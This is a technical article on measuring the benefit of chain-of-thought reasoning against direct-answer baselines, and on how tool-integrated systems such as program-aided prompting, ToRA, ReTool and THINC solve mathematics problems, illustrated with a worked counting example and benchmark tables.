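Chain-of-thought improves Qwen3.5's score nearly twice as much as DeepSeek's when the baseline is a requested direct answer, but slightly less when the baseline is a forced one. When asked for the answer alone, DeepSeek still answered 38.5% of the questions at length, while Qwen3.5 did so for fewer than 1%. The scores in the table count a correct answer in any format. Qwen3.5 usually left out the box that the prompt asked for, so its score on requested answers drops to 11.5% under strict marking.

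The choice of baseline also affects whether chain of thought appears to help larger models more, as Kojima and colleagues concluded in 2022. Ariel and colleagues tested this on eight series of models, each from one developer in several sizes. On MATH-500, the gain rose with model size in seven of the eight series under the requested baseline, but in only four under the forced one.

Mistakes of this kind can lead a team to use chain of thought on the wrong models. Suppose a team can use it on only a third of its models and asks the others for a bare answer. On MATH-500, choosing that third by gains over forced answers lost 13.1 more points per chosen model than choosing it by gains over requested answers.

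On MATH-500, the corrected gain orders 24 of the 406 pairs differently from the requested baseline, compared with 84 for the uncorrected forced gain. On GSM8K the correction helps less, reducing the number from 83 to 48. One reason may be that the 16-token threshold is too low there, since over a third of the GSM8K answers counted as long contained no reasoning. Counting only answers of more than 32 tokens as long reduces the 48 to 21.

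The correction fails on HotpotQA. Many of its answers are long names, so a reply can exceed 16 tokens without any reasoning, and only 20% of the long answers contained a reasoning step. Chain of thought also has a median gain of only 0.7 points over the forced baseline on this test, so small differences between the baselines are enough to change the order of the models.

### What forcing changes

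The forced baseline removes written reasoning, but it also puts the model in an unusual situation. In the table above, Qwen3.5-122B scored 9.6 points higher with forced answers than with requested ones, although it almost never reasoned in either case. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B, which had also written few long answers, went from 36.2% to 50.7% on MATH-500. Beginning these models' replies for them changed their scores by more than many published gains from tools or prompts.

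The effect also appears outside mathematics. Some researchers test models on multiple-choice questions by checking which option letter the model assigns the highest probability as its first token. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) reports that starting the reply with a fixed phrase before this check raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-9B by an average of 25.9 points. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first token is often a poor predictor of the answer that a model trained to follow instructions gives in a full reply.

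The 16-token cap also matters. Lei and colleagues started replies with "The answer is" and an open box but allowed longer replies. Some models then reasoned inside the box, or filled it and went on to explain or revise the answer. When only the first box was counted, the average accuracy of four models on GSM8K and MATH fell from 83.8% to 32.8%. A cap stops such reasoning, but it can also cut off a correct answer that takes many tokens to write. Ariel and colleagues raised the cap to 64 tokens for HotpotQA, and on MATH-500 they left out the 102 questions whose answers are not plain numbers.

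They conclude that neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning. Someone who plans to ask a model for a bare answer should measure the gain over that exact request, including any reasoning the model gives with its answer. A comparison between models needs both baselines, or at least each model's w.

### When reasoning cannot be switched off

It may be impossible to get a direct answer from the newest flagship models. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* lists Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 among the models that reject any request to turn reasoning off. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the other methods don't work either. The models return an error if the user writes the start of the reply, so the forced baseline can't be used. In Anthropic's tests, a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" did not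 stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above, and its default effort is high. A tight token limit also fails, because reasoning counts towards the limit and the reply can end before any answer appears.

These models determine when to reason and may skip it on a simple request. The questions a model answered without reasoning would mostly be easy ones, so they would make a biased baseline. Some other Claude models, including Sonnet 5 and Haiku 5.5, still let users turn reasoning off, but using one of them as the baseline for Fable 5.2 would mix the effect of reasoning with the difference between the two models.

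With open-weight models, researchers can remove the reasoning themselves. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) replaced the reasoning of four models with filler text and made them answer immediately. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 points. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 exam. Larger models solved more of MATH-500 without reasoning, but the share of problems that needed reasoning hardly changed.

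Qwen4-Max depends much less on written steps. On the 100 MATH-500 questions that all the models were tested on, it scored 83.9% with forced answers and 98.9% with chain of thought. Some of those forced answers may come from memory, because the MATH problems have been public since 2021.

Another way to measure this ability is by how long the problems take people. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, a December 2025 LessWrong post, ryan_greenblatt estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, without writing any steps, could solve half of the problems that take a person about 3.5 minutes. He found that this time had been doubling every nine months. The figure is approximate because the human times are the model's own estimates. For comparison, the AIME allows an average of 12 minutes per question.

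### "No reasoning" in tool studies

A table in a tool study may include a row labelled "no reasoning" or "thinking off", and the label can be misleading. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off:

| Test | Mode on | Mode off |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.8%, 4,384 tokens | 82.9%, 958 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3%, 11,395 tokens | 24.0%, 4,062 tokens |

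A reply of 958 tokens is much longer than a bare answer, and 4,062 tokens is several pages of working. Another model judged that 92% to 100% of replies from three sizes of Qwen3 contained reasoning even with thinking mode off. This is partly because of the prompt, which includes an instruction to reason step by step in the AIME example that Wang, Yang and colleagues print. The "off" column therefore shows ordinary chain of thought, which is a reasonable baseline for a tool as long as the researchers describe it that way.

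The label matters most when the model is strong. Suppose a tool system built on Qwen4-Max answered every one of those 100 MATH-500 questions correctly. Its gain would be 1.1 points over chain of thought, 4.5 over requested answers and 16.1 over forced answers. Most of the 16.1-point gain would come from writing out steps, which the model can do without a tool. Any gain over a direct answer has the same problem if the tool system lets the model reason in words or code before it answers.

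Readers can often spot the problem from the length of the replies. For mathematics, Ariel and colleagues found that estimates of w from 50 questions had a correlation of 0.99 with the values from all the questions, and counting w needs no answer key. The token count can reveal a model's reasoning even when a company hides the text. Anthropic charges for reasoning tokens whether or not it shows the text, so a researcher can report how many tokens the model used for a table row labelled "no reasoning".

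## How tool systems solve a mathematics problem

Most tool systems still have the model write out its reasoning. They differ in how much work they move from written steps into a program, and in whether the model reads the program's result before continuing. One problem is enough to compare them: how many integers from 1 to 2,026 are divisible by 3 or 7 but not by 21?

With chain of thought and no tool, a correct reply could read like this:

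> There are 675 multiples of 3 up to 2,026, because 3 × 675 = 2,025. There are 289 multiples of 7, because 7 × 289 = 2,023. A number divisible by both 3 and 7 is a multiple of 21, and there are 96 of those. The question leaves them out, and they are in both lists, so I remove 96 from each. 675 + 289 = 964, and 964 − 2 × 96 = 772. The answer is 772.

A model can miscalculate here, for example by writing 675 + 289 = 954 and ending with 762. It can also set the problem up wrongly, for example by subtracting 96 only once. That gives 868, the count of integers divisible by 3 or 7 with the multiples of 21 still included. Miscalculation becomes more common as the numbers grow. Gao and colleagues compared 25 GSM8K questions with the GSM-Hard versions, which contain larger numbers. For 16 of the questions, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 (often called Codex) wrote almost the same steps for both versions,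 so its main trouble with the harder version was the arithmetic.

### A calculator that corrects the equations

The calculator that Wei and colleagues used corrects arithmetic errors in a finished solution. For example, if the solution contains 675 + 289 = 954 and 954 − 192 = 762, the calculator changes the results to 964 and 772. It does not correct the wrong set-up 675 + 289 − 96 = 868, because the arithmetic there is right.

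A calculator can also spoil a correct solution. If the model writes "2026 / 3 = 675" to count the whole multiples of 3, an ordinary calculator replaces 675 with 675.33. It likewise changes 289 to 289.43 and 96 to 96.48. The final answer becomes 771.81, which counts as correct only if the marking program rounds it.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) found in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* that such a calculator helped only a little. Codex scored 63.1% on GSM8K with plain chain of thought and 65.4% with the calculator, compared with 71.6% when it wrote programs. They blame the calculator's rigid text processing, which misses many calculations. For instance, a calculator that looks only for equations written in symbols cannot correct "twice 96 is 182".

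The calculator that Cobbe and colleagues built runs while the model is still writing, so later steps can use the corrected number. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) reproduces a GSM8K solution in the dataset's bracket notation, in which Natalia sells `48/2 = <<48/2=24>>24` clips in May. After contractors wrote the solutions, a set of fixed rules and a fine-tuned model added the brackets, skipping some lines that could have had them. The model is trained on the brackets as ordinary text, so the calculator works only where the model happens to write a bracket.

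### One program and one run

In program-aided prompting, the model writes a program in place of a worked answer. Gao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues developed the method independently in 2022. The prompt contains a few questions with programs that solve them, followed by the new question. As in the program for Beth's cookies, each quantity has a descriptive name. Gao and colleagues leave the final answers out of their examples, since the interpreter will supply them. For the problem about 2,026, the model might write:

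```
count = 0
for n in range(1, 2027):
    if (n % 3 == 0 or n % 7 == 0) and n % 21 != 0:
        count += 1
answer = count
```

The program goes through all the integers, uses `%` to get the remainder after division, and counts the ones that qualify. The software runs the program once, after the model has finished, and takes the value of `answer`, 772, as the system's answer without returning it to the model.

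Programs have the clearest advantage over words in repetition like this. Chen and colleagues calculate that a model with a 90% chance of getting each addition right would get 50 in a row right less than 1% of the time. The program also needs to read like reasoning. Codex's score on GSM8K fell from 71.6% to 60.2% when they replaced the descriptive variable names with a, b and c, and to 45.8% when they asked for a single equation instead of several steps.

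Python runs the program exactly as written, including any mistakes. Without the brackets around the first two conditions, Python interprets the line as "divisible by 3, or divisible by 7 but not by 21" and returns 868 with no error message. Ending the range at 2026 by mistake makes Python stop at 2,025, which doesn't change the answer here because 2,026 is divisible by neither 3 nor 7. If the question had asked about the integers up to 2,025, the same mistake would have left out 2,025 and given 771.

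Chen and colleagues examined 198 answers marked wrong on numerical questions about company finances. In 47% the model had put the wrong value into a variable, in 33% it had chosen the wrong calculation, and in 15% it had done both. The remaining 5% were correct.

A program can also return the right quantity in the wrong form. In one multiple-choice problem, two trains meet 2.05 hours after 11 a.m., but the options are clock times, so the answer should be 1:03 p.m. For this set of questions, Chen and colleagues passed the program's result back to the model, which finished the problem with ordinary chain of thought.

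### Text and code in turns

Tool-integrated reasoning makes that step back to the model a regular part of the method. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, describe it as a loop. At turn t, the state is

s_t = (x, H_t, E_t)

where x is the problem, H_t is the history of everything written so far, and E_t is the state of the sandbox, an isolated environment that runs the code and keeps its variables in memory. The model takes an action a_t, which is either a piece of text or a piece of code. If it is code, the sandbox runs it and returns an observation o_t, which is the printed output or an error message. The next state is

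s_{t+1} = (x, H_t ⊕ a_t ⊕ o_t, E_{t+1})

where ⊕ means adding to the end of the text. A text action only lengthens the history. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit, which Cheng and colleagues set at 128 tool calls in their tests.

For the problem about 2,026, the model might first explain that multiples of 21 are in both lists, and then run this code:

```
a, b, c = 2026 // 3, 2026 // 7, 2026 // 21
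print(a, b, c)
```

The sign `//` divides and drops the remainder, so the observation is "675 289 96". In the next turn the model can write `print(a + b - 2 * c)` and read 772, because the sandbox still has the three values. It can then run the counting loop as a check. If it had subtracted `c` only once, the formula would have given 868 and the loop 772, and the model could look for the mistake. It could not do this with the correcting calculator or program-aided prompting.

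The no-tool run is the special case in which the model may not use code actions, so it receives no observations and the history contains only its own text. An ordinary model then produces chain of thought, but a model trained on tool use may not. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on solutions that used a sandbox and then tested it without one. On a question about which integers are sums of a fixed number of powers of 2, each with a plus or minus sign, the model wrote Python anyway and made up the output, including the false result that 31 cannot be made from exactly four powers (16 + 16 − 2 + 1 = 31). It then wrote almost the same line of code more than 1,500 times, until it reached its 81,920-token limit. Mixing text-only solutions into the training data reduced the problem.

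In *ToRA*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) use an earlier version of the loop. Their models write some reasoning, then a program, then read its output, for at most three rounds. The team trained Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama models on 16,000 solutions that GPT-4 had written in this format. They then sampled 64 solutions per training question and kept the correct ones. They also kept the beginning of each wrong solution and had a stronger model write the rest. All of the training was imitation learning, with no reinforcement learning.

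Gou and colleagues had GPT-4 solve the MATH problems in three formats. Alternating text and code scored 19.1 points higher than text alone and 9.8 points higher than a program alone. Their own trained models, however, seldom alternated, averaging 1.02 rounds per problem, so a typical solution was one program with some text before and after it. Training without that text lowered scores on MATH by 7.8 to 8.9 points, and by 15 points or more on precalculus.

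Of 100 failed MATH solutions, 38 failed because of faulty reasoning and 21 because the model misread a diagram, which MATH supplies as drawing code. Another 28 were tool failures, in which the library could not solve the problem or the code still failed after several attempts.

### Training a model to decide when to call the tool

Imitation teaches a model to call the tool where its training examples use it. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning so that the model could learn for itself when code helps. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on long written solutions in which they had replaced some of the hand calculation with code and its output. The model then attempted problems with a real code sandbox. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else −1. They gave no reward for calling the tool or for writing code that runs.

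When the model writes the marker that ends a block of code, the software pauses it, runs the code and inserts the output, including any error messages, into the text. The model then continues writing. Training ignores the inserted text because the model did not write it. In one problem about coins, the model called a function named `greedy` that it had not defined in that program. After the error message, it wrote "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope" and ran a corrected version. None of its training examples had been written to teach this kind of correction.

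Feng and colleagues tracked the model's behaviour on AIME problems during training. The share of replies containing code rose to almost 98%, the programs became about five times as long, and the first code appeared earlier in the reply. Replies shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. One problem asks for the largest four-digit number that becomes a multiple of 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1. Before this training, the model worked through the remainders without code and answered 5,624. Afterwards, it used a program to search the possible digits and found the correct answer, 5,694.

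The reward depends only on the final answer. On the problem about 2,026, a model would earn the same reward for running the counting loop, working everything out in words, or working it out in words and then using Python to add the numbers again.

### Code that adds nothing

Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, find that models which alternate text and code often waste the code. Sometimes the model solves the problem in words and runs a program only to confirm the answer. For the 2,026 problem, it would reach 772 and then run `print(675 + 289 - 2 * 96)`, which checks only the last sum.

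The check can also give false confidence. If the model has miscounted the multiples of 7 as 279, it copies 279 into the program, and Python returns 762 without raising an error. At other times the text describes the full algorithm (go through the integers, test each one for divisibility by 3, 7 and 21, and keep a count), and the model then repeats the same work by writing it in Python.

Cheng and colleagues found that models called tools too late or not at all. Qwen3 reasoning models with access to a code sandbox almost never used it. In one solution, the model was using Burnside's lemma, which counts the patterns that are distinct under rotation and reflection by averaging over all the symmetries. The average must be a whole number, but the model's derivation in words gave 2,420 / 32 = 75.625. The model called Python only after this, and it wrote the same faulty assumptions into the code.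 The program rounded down and returned 75. The correct answer was 88, which Cheng and colleagues' trained model found by computing the intermediate counts with code as it went.

### Reasoning in code from the start

Hwang and colleagues responded with THINC, a training method that removes the text between programs. If t is a piece of text, c a program, o its output and a the final answer, ordinary tool-integrated reasoning on a question q has the form

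(q, t₁, c₁, o₁, t₂, c₂, o₂, …, a)

whereas THINC has the form

(q, t₁, c₁, o₁, c₂, o₂, …, a).

In this format, the only text is a short plan at the start. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, produced the training examples by solving problems in the format. The training set consists of 12,200 solutions that were correct, ran without errors, contained at least three programs and spent less than half their tokens on the plan. Versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion weights were fine-tuned on these solutions, then trained with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning lowered the 4-billion-weight model's average accuracy on five sets of competition problems to 48.1%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 78.1%.

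One AIME 2026 problem asks how many integers up to 100 equal a + b + ab for different positive integers a and b. The plan rewrites the expression as (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, and the model writes five programs. The first prints the right answer, 70. The others fix a loop that looked suspicious, split the results into odd and even, count again using the rewritten form, and list the 30 integers that don't qualify. The sandbox starts afresh for every program, unlike that of Cheng and colleagues, so the model has to define its variables again each time.

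In 99.2% of the model's solutions, the final answer appears in the output of at least one program, compared with 88.4% for ReTool and 74.3% for rStar2-Agent, another system trained with reinforcement learning. This is weaker evidence that the code did the reasoning than these figures suggest, because a model that works out 772 in words and then prints 675 + 289 − 192 would also pass the test. The length of the programs is better evidence. The model's programs average 349 lines per solution, compared with 261 for ReTool and 102 for ASTER, a system that encourages frequent tool calls.

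Some of the reasoning is still in words. The prompt for the training examples calls for reasoning in code comments, which Python ignores, and a comment in the AIME solution explains why the loop can stop early. In 2022, Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this when they prompted Codex without examples. They lowered the probability of the `#` sign that begins a comment, because the model tended to reason in comments and neglect the program.

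THINC writes no text between programs, yet it usually recovered when its first one, two or three programs failed. Hwang and colleagues measured how often solutions reached the right answer after their first programs all ended in an error. THINC's rate was 64% to 69% after one, two or three failures, and 33.3% after five. ASTER's rate fell from 52.1% after one failure to 18.5% after five, and rStar2-Agent's fell from 39.1% to zero. Each system's figures cover only the problems on which its own programs failed, so the systems were not recovering from the same difficulties.

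ASTER is the fairest comparison for the format because it starts from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and has similar training. It averaged 73.8% on the five sets, about four points below THINC, but each average has a margin of error of more than four points. THINC also used fewer tool calls per solution, 6.1 compared with 11.1. Hwang and colleagues tested only small models on competition mathematics.

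### What effective use of an interpreter looks like

In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviors that separate strong models from weak ones. They gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a set of symbolic puzzles to solve with code. Qwen3 solved 66.5%, Qwen2.5 36.2% and Llama 3.1 10.3%. They then used another model to search the solutions for four behaviors: checking intermediate results, abandoning an approach that fails, splitting the problem into smaller goals, and working backwards from the desired result.

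Qwen3 showed all four habits most often. It dropped a failing approach in 44% of its solutions, compared with 9% for Qwen2.5 and 7% for Llama 3.1. All three models split problems into smaller goals, so that habit did not distinguish them. Qwen3 also used words such as "let", "check" and "wait" more often.

Checking is a strength here, while Hwang and colleagues count code that merely confirms an answer as a fault. The two findings are compatible if the check is independent of the work it tests. For example, if a model subtracts 96 only once and gets 868, running `print(675 + 289 - 96)` repeats the mistake, but looping over all 2,026 integers exposes it.

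Three models that differ in many other ways cannot show that these habits cause better results, so Payoungkhamdee and colleagues tried to add them. One method was to stop a model from ending its reasoning by inserting one of the words. Inserting "let" twice raised Qwen3-8B's score on the mathematical puzzles from 28.9% to 30.1%, but lowered the 4-billion version's from 32.9% to 30.0%. The other method was to have Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the training solutions so that they contained the four habits, and then to train with the ReTool method. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500:

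| Model | Before training | ReTool training | ReTool training with the habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 22.7% | 51.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.2% | 44.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.8% | 74.0% | 65.6% |

Fine-tuning on the rewritten solutions raised Qwen2.5's score by 4.8 points, a reported relative improvement of 10.7%, and the coding model's by 1.2 points. It lowered Qwen3's score by 8.4 points. Qwen3 was already a reasoning model, and after training on the rewritten solutions it used words such as "wait" and "check" less often than after ordinary ReTool training. When Payoungkhamdee and colleagues started instead from the base version of Qwen3, which had not yet been trained to reason, fine-tuning on the rewritten solutions improved its average score.

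## Why chain of thought is the usual control for a tool system

In one GSM8K question, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly thinks Courtney overstated the number by 20%. To find the number if Kelly is right, a model first has to turn the text into operations. The true number times 1.2 is 48, so the model should divide 48 by 1.2. It then has to do the division and get 40. Sprague and colleagues call these two stages planning and execution. Planning turns a question q into a formal plan S = f(q), and execution turns the plan into an answer, a = solve(S). A model that plans badly might instead take 20% off 48 and get 38.4.

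With chain of thought, the model both plans and executes the solution. In program-aided prompting, it still plans by writing the program, but Python executes it. If the two plans are equally good, the difference in accuracy measures the benefit of outside execution. A comparison with direct answers would mix the tool's effect with that of the written steps, as in the Qwen4-Max example.

Chain of thought is also convenient because it needs no training and works on models that program poorly. Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-001 scored 26.5% on GSM8K with chain of thought but only 8.6% when it had to write programs. Its successor, text-davinci-002, scored 65.8% with programs and 46.9% with chain of thought. Because so many earlier papers report chain-of-thought scores, researchers can copy a baseline instead of running one. Gao and colleagues took their figures for PaLM,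 LaMDA, UL2 and Minerva from three earlier papers, which saved a lot of computing but meant that some of their baselines came from models other than their own.

### Five ways to solve the same problems

Sprague and colleagues tested the split between planning and execution on GSM8K and on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. They ran four models in five settings, all with worked examples in the prompt. Two settings were direct answers and chain of thought. In the other three, the model wrote a Python program as its plan, then either gave the program's result immediately, worked through the program step by step in words, or had a Python interpreter run it.

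GSM8K accuracy:

| Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 20.1% | 39.1% | 32.8% |
| Chain of thought | 56.2% | 86.4% | 96.1% | 94.2% |
| Plan, direct answer | 10.6% | 19.6% | 42.2% | 39.3% |
| Plan, chain of thought | 45.0% | 78.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Plan, interpreter | 59.8% | 80.3% | 94.4% | 90.5% |

GSM-Hard accuracy:

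| Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.9% | 4.4% | 12.8% | 12.3% |
| Chain of thought | 20.3% | 32.4% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Plan, direct answer | 3.0% | 5.5% | 15.8% | 17.4% |
| Plan, chain of thought | 18.7% | 32.4% | 49.7% | 51.5% |
| Plan, interpreter | 44.2% | 57.9% | 68.0% | 70.4% |

A plan helps little when the model must answer immediately, changing the direct-answer score by between −1.9 and +6.5 points. Most of the accuracy came from carrying out the steps, in words or in Python.

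On GSM-Hard the interpreter beat chain of thought by 18 to 26 points, but on GSM8K chain of thought scored higher for every model except Mistral. Sprague and colleagues counted programs that failed to run as wrong answers. Mistral's programs failed 8.6% of the time on GSM8K and 8.9% on GSM-Hard, while the other models' programs failed at most 1.5% of the time, too rarely to explain the interpreter's lower scores on GSM8K. If every failed program from Llama 3.1 8B had been correct, its GSM8K score would have risen from 80.3% to 81.6%, still well below the 86.4% it reached with chain of thought. Most of that gap must come from programs that ran but returned the wrong answer, so this model probably planned less well in code than in words.

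On GSM-Hard, the grading script could not find an answer in 9.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's chain-of-thought replies, while only 1.2% of its programs failed. These unreadable replies could account for up to 9.6 of the 25.5 points gained by using the interpreter.

The GSM-Hard answer key may also favour programs slightly, because Gao and colleagues produced most of it by taking their own system's programs that had solved the original questions and rerunning them with larger numbers. They checked 25 of the programs by hand and found no mistakes, and worked out the last 50 answers themselves. But some of the new questions make no sense. One describes a bumper car rink with 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red, and asks how many are yellow. The original program would return −46,593,607. A model that reasons in words might reasonably answer that the question is impossible, and the marking program would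 count that as wrong.

Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is a "poor (but universal) approximation" to a symbolic solver, a program that computes an answer from a formal plan. They call it poor because models make mistakes in long calculations, and universal because it also works on questions that are hard to write as a program, such as where on a river someone could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. "Poor" fits the results on GSM-Hard well, but not those on GSM8K, where the numbers are small enough for good models to handle.

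Logic tests by Sprague and colleagues show why universality matters. On the simplest deductive puzzles in ContextHub, a logic solver beat chain of thought by 11 to 32 points, but on FOLIO it did worse for all four models. Between 17% and 47% of the FOLIO plans would not run, so they had to replace those answers with random guesses. Unlike chain of thought, which can use a loosely worded plan, a solver needs one in exactly the right format.

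### When the model runs its own program

When program-aided prompting replaces chain of thought, the model writes code instead of words, and Python carries out the steps instead of the model. A gain could come from either change. To separate them, researchers can add a condition in which the model writes the program and then works out the output itself.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues tested Codex without a Python interpreter, having it write a program and then fill in the result itself. They prompted it with worked examples that gave the result after the program, as in `ans = 9`. Codex scored 23.2% on GSM8K this way, compared with 72.0% when Python ran the programs, 65.6% with chain of thought and 19.7% with direct answers. (The paper's text puts the improvement over direct answers at 4.5 points, but these scores differ by 3.5.) Gao and colleagues conclude that the benefit of writing programs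 comes mainly from the interpreter.

The test was harsh, though, because the model had to give the result immediately after the code, without working through it. This is the same as the "plan, direct answer" setting, which also did badly in Sprague and colleagues' experiments. The test shows that writing a program is no substitute for carrying out its steps, but not how well a model can carry them out when it has room to work through them.

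The "plan, chain of thought" setting gives the model that space, and it separates the effect of writing a program from the effect of running it. On GSM-Hard, switching from words to a program that the model worked through itself changed accuracy by only −1.6 to +1.9 points. Running the program in Python then added 18.3 to 25.5 points, so nearly all the gain came from execution. On GSM8K, switching to a program lowered accuracy by 11.2 points for Mistral and 7.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. Running it in Python then raised accuracy by 14.8 points for Mistral but only 1.6 for Llama. For the two strongest models, Python did slightly worse than the model's own working.

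This comparison is still flawed because Sprague and colleagues took the prompts for the two settings from different earlier papers, so Python and the model did not run the same programs. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixed this by having both the model and Python run each program. Six models answered 1,113 questions three times each, across 40 tasks that included arithmetic with long numbers, shortest routes and scheduling. Under one prompt, the model had to reason in words and never use code. Under another, it had to write a Python program and then work through it in the same reply. Python then ran that same program.

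The models scored 17.2% when they reasoned in words, 17.4% when they worked through their own code, and 48.8% when Python ran the code. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between words and self-run code is −0.3 to +0.6 points, so the format made almost no difference on average. Every model gained at least 23 points from the interpreter.

Running the same program both ways also makes it possible to see where the gain comes from. Let C be the event that a program gives the right answer when Python runs it. Let e be the chance that the model gets such a program's result wrong, and r the chance that the model reaches the right answer although the program fails. Then

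gain from Python = P(C) · e − P(not C) · r.

The first term was 33.1% of all attempts and the second was 1.6%, which gives the gain of 31.5 points. The formula also explains the GSM8K results. When numbers are small, a strong model rarely misreads a correct program, so e is close to zero and the gain is small. The gain can be negative if the model sometimes notices that its program is wrong and corrects the answer in words.

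In 70% of failures, the executed program ran normally but returned a wrong answer. The tasks suit an interpreter unusually well because most are standard algorithms that need little planning. All three methods scored zero on ten of the 40 tasks, including sorting. Sorting a list in Python is easy, so the cause was probably the answer format, not the reasoning.

The advantage was smaller for stronger models, which Tong and colleagues tested on 350 of the questions. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in words, 41.4% with self-run code and 54.0% with Python. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5%, but these scores exclude many replies and cover only 330, 158 and 138 questions respectively. Counting the excluded replies as wrong would change the scores to 49.7%, 33.1% and 30.6%, reversing their order. These results are too incomplete to show whether Claude benefits from the interpreter.

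Other researchers have also found that models struggle to execute code without an interpreter. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025) reports little benefit over ordinary reasoning when six models had to write code for data-structure problems and trace it themselves. In *ReMind* (2025), five models wrote correct solutions to a set of short programming tasks, but none always predicted its own code's output correctly, and the weakest was right only 55.3% of the time.

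Tong and colleagues argue mathematically that code should be no worse than prose. In their model, a written solution contains the information that determines the answer plus irrelevant variation in wording, and prose has all the variation of code and some more. A linear predictor then does at least as well with code as with prose. The proof assumes that the extra words never carry useful information, which may not hold for word problems. Some of their own data suggest that prose can be better. When they translated Claude Haiku 4.5's programs into prose and gave them back to the model, it scored 52.0%, compared with 56.5% when it read its own original prose and 39.0% with only the question.

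### Problems that only a tool can solve

So far Python has only been a more reliable way to do what a model could attempt in words. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue that it also makes new solutions possible. They define a model's empirical support as the set of solutions it writes with at least some small probability ε:

supp_ε(p) = {y : p(y | x) ≥ ε}

where x is the problem and y a complete solution. They then imagine a problem whose solution needs the output of a random oracle, a black box that returns a random but fixed string of m bits for each input. A model with access to the oracle can look the string up. A model without it has to guess, so its probability of writing the same solution is smaller by a factor of 2^−m. For m = 256, the output length of the common hash function SHA-256, the chance is practically zero. For a suitable ε, the solution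 is in the tool system's support but outside the text-only model's.

The other theorem is closer to ordinary mathematics. A Python loop over N numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, however large N is, while checking the numbers one by one in words takes a number of tokens proportional to N. So for any token budget that fits the program, there is a problem size beyond which the model can no longer carry out the procedure in words but can still write the program.

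The argument assumes that both systems use the same language model and that the tool system can always ignore its tool and write exactly what the text-only model would have written. Real systems may not behave like this, because tool instructions change the prompt and training with a tool can change how a model reasons without it. Cheng and colleagues found this when their model kept writing code and inventing the output. A tool system can therefore fail on some problems that the text-only model solves, while also solving new ones.

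The token-budget theorem also applies to a strategy, and a problem may have more than one. Take the earlier problem of counting the integers divisible by 3 or 7 but not by 21, and raise the limit from 2,026 to 10 million. A model cannot check 10 million integers in words, but it can still find the answer by doing three divisions and calculating 3,333,333 + 1,428,571 − 2 × 476,190 = 3,809,524.

Lin and Xu tested their theory with Qwen3-8B on 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions. They sampled 256 replies to each problem and counted a problem as solvable if at least one reply was correct. The tool system could solve 82.0% of the problems and the text-only model 68.4%. The tool system alone solved 15.4% of the problems, and the text-only model alone solved 1.8%. Some of this large gain may come from training, because Lin and Xu trained the tool system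 with reinforcement learning but describe the text-only baseline simply as Qwen3-8B.

### Different methods with and without a tool

Lin and Xu also used a model to rate how easily a program could solve each problem. Even on the problems least suited to a program, the tool system was about nine points ahead. They attribute this partly to a change in how the model plans, since it can test a guess with a short program before trying to prove it. The split between planning and execution assumes that the plan stays the same when the tool is added, but a model with an interpreter may plan differently.

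One of their examples asks about polygons with m sides of length a and n sides of length b, where a and b are different and all the corners lie on a circle of radius a + b. The task is to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, for which such a polygon exists. Writing x for a/(a + b), the model worked out that the sides fit around the circle when

m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

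for some x between 0 and 1 other than 1/2. It then wrote a program that went through all 10,000 pairs and checked whether the left side minus π changed sign on either side of x = 1/2. The program counted 940 pairs.

This would be impractical by hand, and it is unnecessary. The difference between the two sides of the equation is π(n − 6)/6 at x = 0 and π(m − 6)/6 at x = 1. At x = 1/2 it is positive exactly when m + n is at least 13. The sign therefore changes if m + n is at least 13 and either m or n is 5 or less, which gives 910 pairs, or if m + n is at most 12 and either m or n is 7 or more, which gives another 30. The total is again 940, and a short further argument rules out any other solutions.

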